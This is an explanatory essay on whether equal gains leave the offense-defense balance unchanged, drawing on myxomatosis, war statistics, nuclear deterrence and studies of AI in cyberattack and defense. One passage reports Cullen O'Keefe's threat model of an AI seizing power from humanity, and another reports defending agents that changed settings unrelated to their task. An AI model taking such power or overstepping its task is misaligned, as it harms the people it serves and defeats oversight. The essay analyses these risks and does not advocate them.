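Kerr and colleagues call this history an arms race. They point out that a similar new disease appeared separately in Britain, where rabbits had also become resistant, even though the British and Australian viruses shared almost no mutations.

Cooke and colleagues disagree, at least with the idea of a strict arms race in which each side's improvement drives the other's. They collected 37 tests of Australian rabbits from 1950 to 1995 and found that resistance climbed quickly for ten years, barely changed for the next 10 to 15, and then climbed again.

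They attribute the steps to events outside the contest between rabbits and virus. After the first outbreaks, the few surviving rabbits had plenty of food and many young. Once rabbits were numerous again, those that survived the virus often died anyway. At Lake Urana in the late 1960s, a fifth of the young rabbits recovered from the disease but died soon afterwards, apparently from lack of food. The second rise came after Australia introduced European rabbit fleas, which spread the virus among young rabbits in winter.

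This is good evidence against a steady race, but it covers only the rabbits' resistance. The researchers also tested with stronger viruses as resistance grew, which could distort the trend, although changes in rabbit numbers broadly match it. Resistance could have risen in steps for reasons outside the race and still have driven the virus to adapt later.

Absolute harm to wild rabbits fell during the contest. The worst losses came at the start, when a new virus infected animals that had no defense against it, rather than after decades of escalation. An evenly matched race may therefore be less dangerous to those in it than a sudden advantage for the attacker.

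### Who pays for escalation?

Evolutionary races burden both the rivals and bystanders, but only the rivals get something in return. Farmers have to buy vaccines but keep their flocks, and resistant garter snakes crawl more slowly but can eat newts. A bystander who kept a few unvaccinated hens in 1907 could expect an outbreak of Marek's disease to kill few of them, but today it could kill nearly all.

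In 2018, myxoma virus acquired four new genes and began to infect Iberian hares as well as rabbits. Hare numbers then fell dramatically, according to *Enrichment and Reduction of Microsatellite Regions in the Myxoma Virus Genome*. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* describes the virus's later arrival among brown hares in Austria. The jump to hares happened because the virus was still circulating in Europe more than 60 years after its release. The evolutionary race with rabbits doesn't explain it, since the new genes probably came from another poxvirus.

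Hanifin and colleagues report that some of the newts that garter snakes eat carry up to 14 milligrams of poison, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. People have had no part in the newts' race with snakes and have evolved no resistance. Still, the poison harms only an animal that tries to eat the newt, so people can easily avoid it, whereas a chicken can't avoid the dust in its barn.

How much bystanders suffer therefore depends on both how strong the threat has become and how easily it reaches them. Attack software is more like the dust than the newt, because anyone with a copy can use it against new targets. If AI helps criminals build tools that can break into a well-defended bank, the bank may improve its defenses and stay as safe as before. But a small clinic running ten-year-old software would then face tools more powerful than anyone would have needed to attack it.

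## Did earlier weapons change who wins or how many die?

Over six centuries, armies have gone from pikes to guided missiles, and rivals have usually copied each other's new weapons before long. If equal gains leave the balance of power unchanged and raise the stakes, wars should have become deadlier over that time, with neither attackers nor defenders gaining a lasting advantage.

### Six centuries of war deaths

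The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology rarely changes the offense-defense balance. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when cavalry still charged with swords, as in 1940, when armies had tanks and bombers. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why earlier technological revolutions didn't. He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

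Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI policy, replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. He argued that the balance is specific to each pair of rivals, and that strong defenses can increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War.

European history offers some support for the idea that the offense-defense balance could shift a long way without pushing the death rate in a predictable direction. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, judged the balance by how wars unfolded. From 1648 to 1789, wars were frequent and destructive and often dragged on for years without a decisive battle, which suggests that defense had the advantage. From 1815 to 1914, they were rarer, shorter and more decisive. Fearon argues that strong offense makes the result of a war more variable, so a ruler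 who risks losing the throne, and not just a border province, has more reason to stay at peace.

O'Keefe also pointed out that a temporary advantage can have permanent effects. Many states have destroyed weaker societies, and those societies didn't recover when the conqueror's advantage faded. O'Keefe is concerned about an AI that tries to seize power from humanity. Tabarrok's explanation for the stability might not apply to such an AI, because it might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, for example if it made the air unbreathable.

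The graph's logarithmic scale also makes the death rate look steadier than it is, as O'Keefe noted in agreement with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On such a scale, a rise from 2 deaths per 100,000 people to 20 looks the same as a rise from 20 to 200. In a world of two billion people, the first rise adds 360,000 deaths a year and the second adds 3.6 million. Even a flat rate means more deaths as the population grows, and the world had roughly four times as many people in 1940 as in 1640, so the same rate meant roughly four times as many deaths.

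The peaks in the world's death rate from war have risen, though the long-run average hasn't. By O'Keefe's reading of the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several in each later century did. A reader of O'Keefe's essay suggested that the peaks may have risen because more countries fought at the same time, not because wars became deadlier for the countries in them. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people but hardly affected the world's death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

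### Who wins when both armies improve

Battle records are more direct evidence about relative power. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, published *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), which compares the sizes of opposing forces with the results of their battles. A companion post a week later does the same for 752 modern engagements. The last column below adds the ratio-form contest's prediction, with *m* = 1, for the middle of each range.

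| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, 1600–1900 | Attacker won, 1904–1991 | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 54% of 81 | 42% of 77 | 43% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% of 71 | 55% of 150 | 56% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% of 38 | 59% of 123 | 64% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 50% of 16 | 71% of 56 | 69% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 57% of 7 | 83% of 53 | 73% |

When the armies were close to equal in size, attackers won slightly more than half the time in both periods, even though firepower had grown enormously. But attackers choose when to fight, so if a new weapon made attacking harder, sensible generals would attack less often and only with better prospects, and their success rate might hardly change. The two sets of battles also differ, since the first consists mostly of one-day field battles and the second of fights between divisions.

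The ratio form fits the later data fairly well at these force ratios. It does worse when attackers had four to six times as many troops. It predicts that they would win 83% of those battles, but they won 65%, partly because some of the attacks were only probes. The fit doesn't settle whether equal gains cancel out, because the institute sorted the battles by force ratio, which can't show whether each side's chance of winning would stay the same if both forces grew tenfold.

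Casualties show the same pattern as victories. *Trends in Land Combat* (Helmbold, 1998), a study for the US Army, found no trend over 400 years in the ratio of attacker to defender casualties. The median ratio was about 0.85, counting prisoners as well as killed and wounded.

Some armies gained a large advantage from new weapons, usually by learning to use them first. Germany's early lead in using tanks changed the balance of power between particular countries, but it may have done little to the balance between attack and defense. Tanks are the standard example of a weapon that favors attack because of Germany's victories early in the Second World War. Yet Fearon observes that analysts thought defense had the advantage in Cold War Europe, where both sides had plenty of tanks.

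The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), another study for the US Army, goes further. It examines weapons from the Macedonian pike onward and concludes that, until the atomic bomb, no new weapon had changed the international balance of power merely by being deadlier, though new ways of fighting had. When Germany surprised its opponents in 1918 and 1940, they were already familiar with every weapon it had. Both sides had access to much the same tools, but Germany gained far more from them.

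### Adapting until it costs too much

Another explanation for stable death rates is that people adapt until risk returns to a level they accept. In the 19th century, an assassin had to get close to a president because guns were inaccurate at long range. With a modern rifle, an assassin can shoot from half a kilometer away. That change alone might have led to many more assassinated presidents, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

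On this argument, the cheapest effective countermeasure limits the damage a new weapon can do, and owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any protection that costs less than the ships it would otherwise lose.

But a rational defender doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to its old level. Suppose the carrier had a 1% chance of being sunk before drones and has a 50% chance afterward. A $1 billion shield cuts that to 10%, which saves $4 billion in expected losses, so the navy buys it. A second $1 billion shield would cut the risk to 5% but save only $500 million, so the navy doesn't buy it. The navy has then spent $1 billion more and still faces ten times the original risk.

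Defenders also often adapt after a disaster. A rifleman killed John F. Kennedy in an open car in 1963, long after accurate rifles had become common. Defenders can learn this way only if they survive the first attack. Not all of them can afford the countermeasure, and a school has far less to spend than a president's guards do.

### Two hundred times the firepower

Soldiers' response to deadlier weapons is the best-measured case of adaptation. Trevor Dupuy, the US Army colonel and historian who directed the 1964 study, wanted to know why armies weren't suffering far heavier losses as weapons improved. His team gave each weapon a lethality index by multiplying factors such as its rate of fire, range, accuracy, and the number of people one shot could hit. They added the indices for all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men and compared the total with the area the force occupied.

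| War | Lethality of the force (millions) | Area (square miles) | Square miles per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| First World War | 233 | 140 | 0.6 |
| Second World War | 1,281 | 1,727 | 1.3 |

From Napoleon to the Second World War, a military force's lethality and the area it spread over both grew more than 200-fold. In the two wars in between, soldiers had not spread out enough for the weapons they faced, and both wars brought heavy casualties and stalemate. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, the British army had more than 50,000 men killed or wounded, many while advancing in massed formations against entrenched troops.

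The researchers called these calculations crude, and four wars are too few to establish a general rule. Other data show that battles became less deadly for soldiers. Helmbold found that the share of an army killed, wounded, missing or captured in a battle fell by about a third per century. At that rate, a loss of 20% in 1600 would have fallen to about 4% by 2000. The data vary widely around this trend, and the records of early wars overrepresent large and bloody battles.

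Dupuy attributed the change to fear. He wrote in a 1989 paper, quoted in *Human Factors In Warfare* (Woodford, 2017), that 17th-century soldiers had begun to spread out without orders because they sensed they were approaching "the limit of the punishment men can stand." This is close to the idea that people adapt until risk returns to a level they accept.

Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat*, retested Dupuy's account and partly disagreed. The number of soldiers per kilometer of front stayed about the same from 1600 through the American Civil War, which conflicts with the claim that soldiers were already spreading out in the 17th century. Losses per day were flat until the Napoleonic Wars, then fell. Lawrence could find no simple correlation between dispersion and casualties, and suggested that fighting from farther away and making better use of cover mattered too. He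 measured only the width of each force, because its depth is hard to determine, so his figures aren't directly comparable with Dupuy's. But he agreed that, over time, the changes armies made to protect themselves had outweighed the growth in lethality.

Those changes made fronts continuous and stretched battles from a day to weeks or months. Commanders needed better communications to control scattered troops and better intelligence to find a hidden enemy. The 1964 study estimated that armies took about 20 years to adapt to a new weapon, from first trying it out to using it fully effectively, and that this delay had barely changed in a century, even though inventions were arriving faster. If the same is true of organizations adopting AI, a new model could be obsolete long before most defenders have learned to use it.

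### Have wars become larger or rarer?

Wars can kill more people even as battles get safer, because countries can fight more battles or send more soldiers. Helmbold found that battle deaths per interstate war rose by about 40% per century between 1820 and 1979, while deaths relative to the number of people and months involved tended to fall. The rise might be due entirely to the two world wars, or to an unusually peaceful late 19th century.

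The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether there has been any real trend. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, from conflicts with 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to the Second World War, with 16.6 million. Clauset built a model with no underlying trend in war size, which keeps the historical starting dates but gives each war a number of battle deaths drawn at random from the 95 real totals.

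Neither the world wars nor the "long peace" that many scholars believe began after 1945 requires a change in the underlying risk of war. Clauset defined large wars as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or about one every six years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or about one every 13 years. But 62% of Clauset's simulated histories, which held the underlying risk constant, contained a stretch at least as long with as few large wars, and 11% contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

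A real change is still possible. Large wars have been half as frequent since 1940, but by Clauset's calculation that pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before chance became an unlikely explanation. Wars vary so much in size that even a real halving would be hard to detect. Clauset concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. Studies that divide war deaths by world population usually find a decline. Clauset objects that this method assumes each additional person adds equally to the expected violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Per-person figures are still useful for measuring an individual's risk, but they can fall while wars stay the same size. Clauset's figures count only battle deaths and leave out civil wars, which Helmbold found were starting more often.

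Under the model, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War is 43% per century. That figure depends heavily on a single event. At the historical rate, a century has about 52 wars. If each has a 1-in-95 chance of being that large, the chance of at least one is 1 − (94/95)⁵², or about 42%. The simple model can't produce a war larger than any in the past, so it can't estimate the risk of a large nuclear war.

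### When neither side can defend itself

A city can't spread out or take cover as an army can, so nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the idea that people will adapt. The 1964 study treated them as the one exception to its rule about new weapons, because their power alone had changed national strategy. They had created a military balance in Europe despite the Communist countries' far larger ground forces.

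By then, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear arsenals, and neither could reliably stop the other from destroying its cities. Their gains didn't have to be exactly equal, since a country that can already destroy its rival gains little from more destructive power. Neither side could expect to win a full-scale war, and the worst possible war could now kill hundreds of millions of people instead of tens of millions. Tabarrok's graph can't show this increase in the stakes because no such war has happened.

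The two countries relied on *deterrence*, which prevents an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. Suppose that a country would gain *G* from a successful attack and lose *R* if its victim struck back, and that the victim would do so with probability *q*. Attacking is worthwhile only if

*G* > *q* × *R*.

If retaliation would make an attacker lose a thousand times what it hoped to gain, even a 1% chance of retaliation makes the expected loss ten times the hoped-for gain. So deterrence can work even though neither side can block the other's missiles.

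Deterrence requires that the victim's weapons survive the first attack. Fearon explains that nuclear weapons favor defense if each side keeps them where the other can't destroy them, but favor attack if they are on bombers parked together at exposed airfields. In the second case, whoever strikes first might escape retaliation, so each side has a reason to attack before the other does. Equal arsenals can therefore make war more or less likely, depending on how the two sides deploy them.

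The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. American and Chinese armies fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China had no nuclear weapons then. Fearon notes that the arrival of nuclear weapons has coincided with peace between major powers. Because these weapons favor defense when deployed safely, Fearon counts this as support for the theory that war is more likely when attack has the advantage. By Clauset's calculation, however, decades with few large wars are common even when the underlying risk of war has not changed. The record is consistent both with deterrence working well and with a risk of failure that is small each year but serious over a century.

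Deterrence also works best when there are few potential attackers and the victim can identify them. A missile's path shows where it came from, and a government has cities, territory and its own survival to lose. If the victim can't tell who attacked, *q* falls toward zero. If the attacker has nothing the victim can threaten, *R* falls toward zero too. More actors also make it more likely that at least one won't respond to threats. Suppose that each actor independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance in a given year of attacking regardless of the consequences. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.9% with nine actors and 63% with a thousand.

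A ransomware gang is much harder to deter than a nuclear state. It can hide its identity, route its attack through other people's computers, and operate from a country that won't arrest its members. Even if investigators identify the gang, it has no cities that a victim such as a hospital could threaten in return.

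## Do hackers and security teams benefit equally from the same AI?

A hospital that can't deter a ransomware gang has to keep it out, or recover quickly when it gets in. Whether AI makes that easier depends on the first of the four claims, that AI raises the capability of attackers and defenders by the same factor. Researchers have tested this claim by having the same model both attack and defend in games, simulations and live matches.

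### Programs that crash each other

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. They take turns running one instruction at a time, and any warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including an opponent's code. Warriors plant instructions to crash their opponents, and the last one running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve "warriors", programs that fight each other. In each round, the model repeatedly rewrote programs, and the researchers' software kept the best fighters. Each new champion had to beat the starting warrior and all the previous champions.

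Warriors bred against a single opponent were specialists that, on average, beat or tied only 28% of 294 human-written warriors. The researchers then ran many rounds from 96 starting points and tested the champions on human-written warriors that the champions had not trained on. The champions' average score rose from round to round, and one beat or tied 85% of these warriors.

This improvement against unfamiliar opponents is escalation, because warriors that had adapted only to their latest rivals would not be expected to improve against others. The result depended partly on keeping earlier champions as opponents. When each new warrior had to beat only the previous champion, the champions often formed loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against all the earlier champions cut these loops by 77%. Hackers and security teams also keep records of old attacks, so their contests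 may escalate for the same reason.

But the game can't show which side benefits more from AI, because every warrior attacks and defends with the same code, and the older champions can't adapt.

### One gang and many victims

Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulated a ransomware gang that attacks many organizations over and over, with AI on both sides. In each round, the gang ranks its targets by expected profit and attacks as many profitable ones as it can afford. It demands slightly less than the victim's data is worth. An attack succeeds with probability

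*p* = 1 − *e*⁻ʳ,

where *r* is the gang's AI level divided by the target's. If the levels are equal, the gang gets in 63% of the time. Doubling the gang's level raises this to 86%, and doubling the target's lowers it to 39%. Doubling both changes nothing, so the formula assumes that equal gains cancel out. The simulation can still test whether the gains stay equal.

The gang more often ended up with a higher AI level than its targets, and its growing wealth paid for more attacks. Li and Liao think this is probably because their gang learns from all its attacks, while each target learns only from attacks on itself. If the gang attacks 50 organizations in a round, it has 50 experiences to learn from and each victim has one.

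The attacker's advantage therefore comes largely from an assumption about who shares information. Real defenders can do better than the simulated ones by sharing what they learn. A security company with thousands of customers can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest, and hospitals can warn each other through bodies such as Health-ISAC. Real gangs may also keep their methods from one another.

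### Fifteen-minute matches

*Cybersecurity AI* tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders in 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team ran two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. One agent defended the team's own machine, which it fully controlled from the start. The other attacked the opposing team's machine and began with only its network address.

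| Result | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 24% |
| Did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15% |

Defense looks much easier than attack in the first two rows, but a team counted in the second row might have fixed one flaw and left another open, or knocked out the service it was supposed to protect. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When defenders also had to keep services running, their success rate fell by more than half, to four percentage points below the attackers' rate.

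Because there were only 23 matches, that gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 22 points in the attackers' favor to 14 in the defenders'. The short matches also left little time for multi-stage attacks, and people had to step in when agents got stuck.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would measure how hard each job is for one model, not how much each side gains from a better one. If a newer model in both roles doubled the rate of break-ins but raised the rate of working defenses by only a tenth, attackers would have gained far more, whatever the starting rates. To test whether both sides gain equally, researchers would have to rerun the same matches with successive models and compare how the two rates change.

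### Why attacks are easier to automate

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can tell when something has worked, for example because malicious software makes contact from inside the victim's network, so an AI agent can keep trying until an attack works, with little supervision. Defenders often have no such signal. If a hospital adds a firewall rule and nobody breaks in that month, the rule may have stopped an intruder, or nobody may have tried.

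Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers, because defenders work on systems that other people are using. A bad firewall rule can stop part of a business from working. Chismon said some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

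This kind of approval can cancel most of a gain in speed. Suppose a hospital's AI proposes 200 changes a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, so the analyst can approve at most 48 in an eight-hour day. If a new model proposed 2,000 changes that each took as long to check, the limit would still be 48. The hospital would benefit only if the model also made checking faster or proposed more valuable changes.

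The argument is strongest for changes that are hard to undo or that affect many people. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk uses, such as using AI to summarize threat reports. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC also has more ambitious plans for "red" agents to find weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Chismon said making such autonomous action safe enough is an unsolved problem.

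Software makers have an easier task than the people who run live networks. They can test a repair on a copy of the program, where a mistake harms nobody, and check that the attack no longer works and everything else still does. So they too can measure success, though a patch can pass the tests and still leave a way in. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study, co-authored by Hoodlet, of how often AI-written patches succeed. A failure rate of one half would be tolerable if the maker caught the bad patches before release, but dangerous if customers trusted them.

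### What defenders can do that attackers can't

Defenders also have advantages that AI could strengthen. Lohn's review of the literature on cyber conflict collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose whom to strike, when and for what purpose, and need to succeed only once. Defenders design the network, can watch what happens on it, and can prepare to recover from a break-in.

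From these and other arguments, Lohn derived 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict, and found no single answer to which side it would help. The effects often work against each other. AI makes digital systems larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, but it could also reduce the number of network connections they have to monitor, according to CSET's summary. It could replace people who make predictable mistakes with software that has its own flaws. A hospital that hands its scheduling to AI and drops its manual procedures might run better on most days but cope worse during an attack. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary and uncertain.

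Defenders may also benefit from access to source code, the human-readable text of a program. A company that keeps its source code secret can search it directly, while outsiders have only the compiled program that customers run. AI seems to be reducing that advantage. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI agents looked for bugs in 12 compiled components of the core of Windows. With the same search budget, the best model found 116 distinct bugs, the second best 56, and another leading model 25. Attackers can therefore find many bugs without the source code, but how many either side finds depends heavily on which model it has.

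Everyone can read the code of open-source software, but its makers still have an advantage because they know what the program is supposed to do and can change it. A patch permanently removes a flaw, no matter how many attackers know about it or how good their models are, but it protects only the customers who install it.

Defenders can also get a new model before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos so they could search important software for flaws. The value of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before it ends.

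### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to *maintainers*, the people who look after each project and who are often volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
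| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Not all of the reported flaws have been confirmed, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside review. Some of those may be false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the ledger behind this dashboard. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while total findings had grown by almost 12,000.

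The count of 217 is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, notes that maintainers had released patches for 629 of the reported flaws, whether or not they had replied to the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the subject.

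Even with the higher count, far more flaws have been reported than patched. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a mailing list post archived by Openwall (2026). Over the next five months or so, it reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Many of these reports were recent, so some patches may still be in progress.

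Fixing a confirmed software flaw is usually quick, but assessing reports of possible flaws can be slow. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) explained that people can generate reports easily, but that assessing one takes hours to days. Of 34 Anthropic reports about curl, he found that 19 described no security flaw and six described low-severity flaws. He had yet to assess the other nine.

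Attackers have to sort through false alarms too. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argued that anyone can now get such findings from a model, and that attackers probably face the same bottleneck as maintainers in working out which are real. But they don't have to work through the whole pile. Take the 25 curl reports that Stenberg had assessed, six of which were real. A maintainer has to check all 25. An attacker who checked them in random order would expect to reach a real flaw by about the fourth, and could stop there if it was useful. (These six might not have been, given their low severity.)

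Better checking before flaws are reported can leave maintainers with fewer reports to handle. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick runs a small search and verifies every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That is a much better rate than Anthropic's, but the checking takes time, which limits how many flaws such a search can handle.

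### Do different models find the same flaws?

An unpatched flaw does more harm if attackers know about it. In the ten-flaw model, the attacker had no zero-days left when the defender found the same flaws. How much a defender gains from searching therefore depends partly on whether its AI tools find the same flaws as the attacker's.

Linux maintainers have received many reports of the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, who works on the security of the kernel, the core of Linux, said that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and duplicates arrived every day, which had never happened before, according to his comment quoted by Willison (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools. The project's documentation warns that several researchers often find bugs of this kind on the same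 day, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported.

However, duplicates can be common even if any two searchers rarely find the same flaw. Suppose 100 researchers each find ten flaws at random out of 1,000. About nine in ten pairs of researchers would have no flaws in common, yet about 370 of the 1,000 reports would describe a flaw that someone else had already reported.

In direct comparisons, AI models found mostly different flaws in the same code. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reported that the security company Echo had three models scan the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed false alarms and repeats, 121 possible flaws remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. If an attacker used one of these models and a defender used the other two, the defender would miss about 70% of the attacker's findings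 on average. In *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, Markovic (2026) reported even less agreement in a study by another security company.

Tests with known flaws show much more overlap. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten other models on 95 real flaws that AI had discovered, and together they found 84. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the best AI agents each caught about three in four flaws in proposed changes to software, and the three leading agents together caught about nine in ten. These three tend to miss the same flaws, because if their misses were unrelated, all three would have missed fewer than one flaw in 50 rather than about one in ten.

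These results are compatible if some flaws are much easier to find than others. *PROBE* (2026) ran one model nine times on software with bugs that human maintainers had fixed. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that all nine had missed. A scan of a large project finds only a fraction of its flaws, so two models can report different flaws even if each could have found the other's. Some of Echo's 121 possible flaws may also have been false alarms, which would lower the rate of agreement.

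A defender with enough money can search repeatedly and so find more of the flaws an attacker would find. In *HoF-Bench*, a single pass found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes, and mixing models worked slightly better than repeating the best one. Twelve passes by three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by the strongest model found 65 for $128. An attacker can search repeatedly too, but the defender's extra passes remove more of the easy flaws that both sides would find.

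The same approach gives less protection from skilled attackers. In *PROBE*, two runs of the same model agreed with each other far more than either agreed with human maintainers, even about bugs of the same type. A hospital's supplier that relied only on AI scans might therefore fix most of the security holes a novice with a chatbot would find but miss some an expert would notice.

### Which defenders gain the most

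The organizations best placed to use AI were often the best defended already. Lohn points out that large firms can pay skilled teams to work around the clock, while smaller ones can't afford large teams or the most talented people. The NCSC expects AI to amplify a defender's strengths and weaknesses without making up for poor foundations, according to a June 2026 post quoted in Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named*. For example, a firm without a complete list of its machines has to find them before it can ask an AI agent which ones need a patch.

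Access has also been uneven. Anthropic first gave its strongest model to a small group of organizations. It then widened access in August 2026 through its Claude Security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, both announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of that product get the results of the model's scans but can't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). That may be enough for many small organizations, because they have nobody to run the model, though the scans help only if someone can act on the results.

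Small organizations can also benefit from AI without using it themselves. Lohn notes that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organizations, since a company may buy antivirus software from one firm and protection against floods of traffic from another. If a hospital keeps its email with a large cloud provider, the provider can use AI to find a flaw and fix it for every customer overnight, so the hospital gets the full benefit without doing any work.

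The hospital's infusion pumps are different, because each hospital has to test and install the patches itself. Suppose the pumps' maker starts using AI and goes from releasing two patches a month to ten, while the hospital's staff can install only four. The hospital used to keep up, but now it falls behind by six patches a month and has 72 left to install after a year. The flaws were there before, but each new patch shows attackers where to look, and AI can help them turn that clue into a working attack. The hospital may therefore be in more danger even though the maker's product is safer than it was.

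## Have cyberattacks and their costs grown since both sides got AI?

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform both attack and defense within months. Martin reported that by late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

When the NCSC published its annual review on November 3, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But experts still hadn't seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number vendors were uncovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

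Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that attackers were using software designed for testing defenses, which lets AI agents carry out a break-in. These tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, and cost little to run with open models or access from illegal resellers. But they exploited familiar weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new capability. They were also easy to detect, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

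On December 5, the FBI issued a similar warning about one of these tools, Artex, and others like it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. Earlier that week, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

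These warnings are good evidence that attackers use AI more than before, but weaker evidence that there are more attacks. If a gang made 100 attacks by hand in August and 100 with AI in October, AI-assisted attacks would rise from none to 100, but the total wouldn't change. But the rise that the NCSC described on November 24 had begun two months earlier, so the reports from September and early November may have been calm partly because evidence takes time to arrive.

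### Twice as many flaws

Counts of software flaws are more precise. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the CVE list, a public catalog of known flaws, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's separate catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited had 1,363 entries for 2026. That is about 1.4% of the number of new flaws, a share VulnCheck described as stable.

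*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 884 exploited flaws in 2025, or 1.8% of that year's new flaws. With seven weeks of 2026 still to go, the share had fallen to 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws had risen by 54%.

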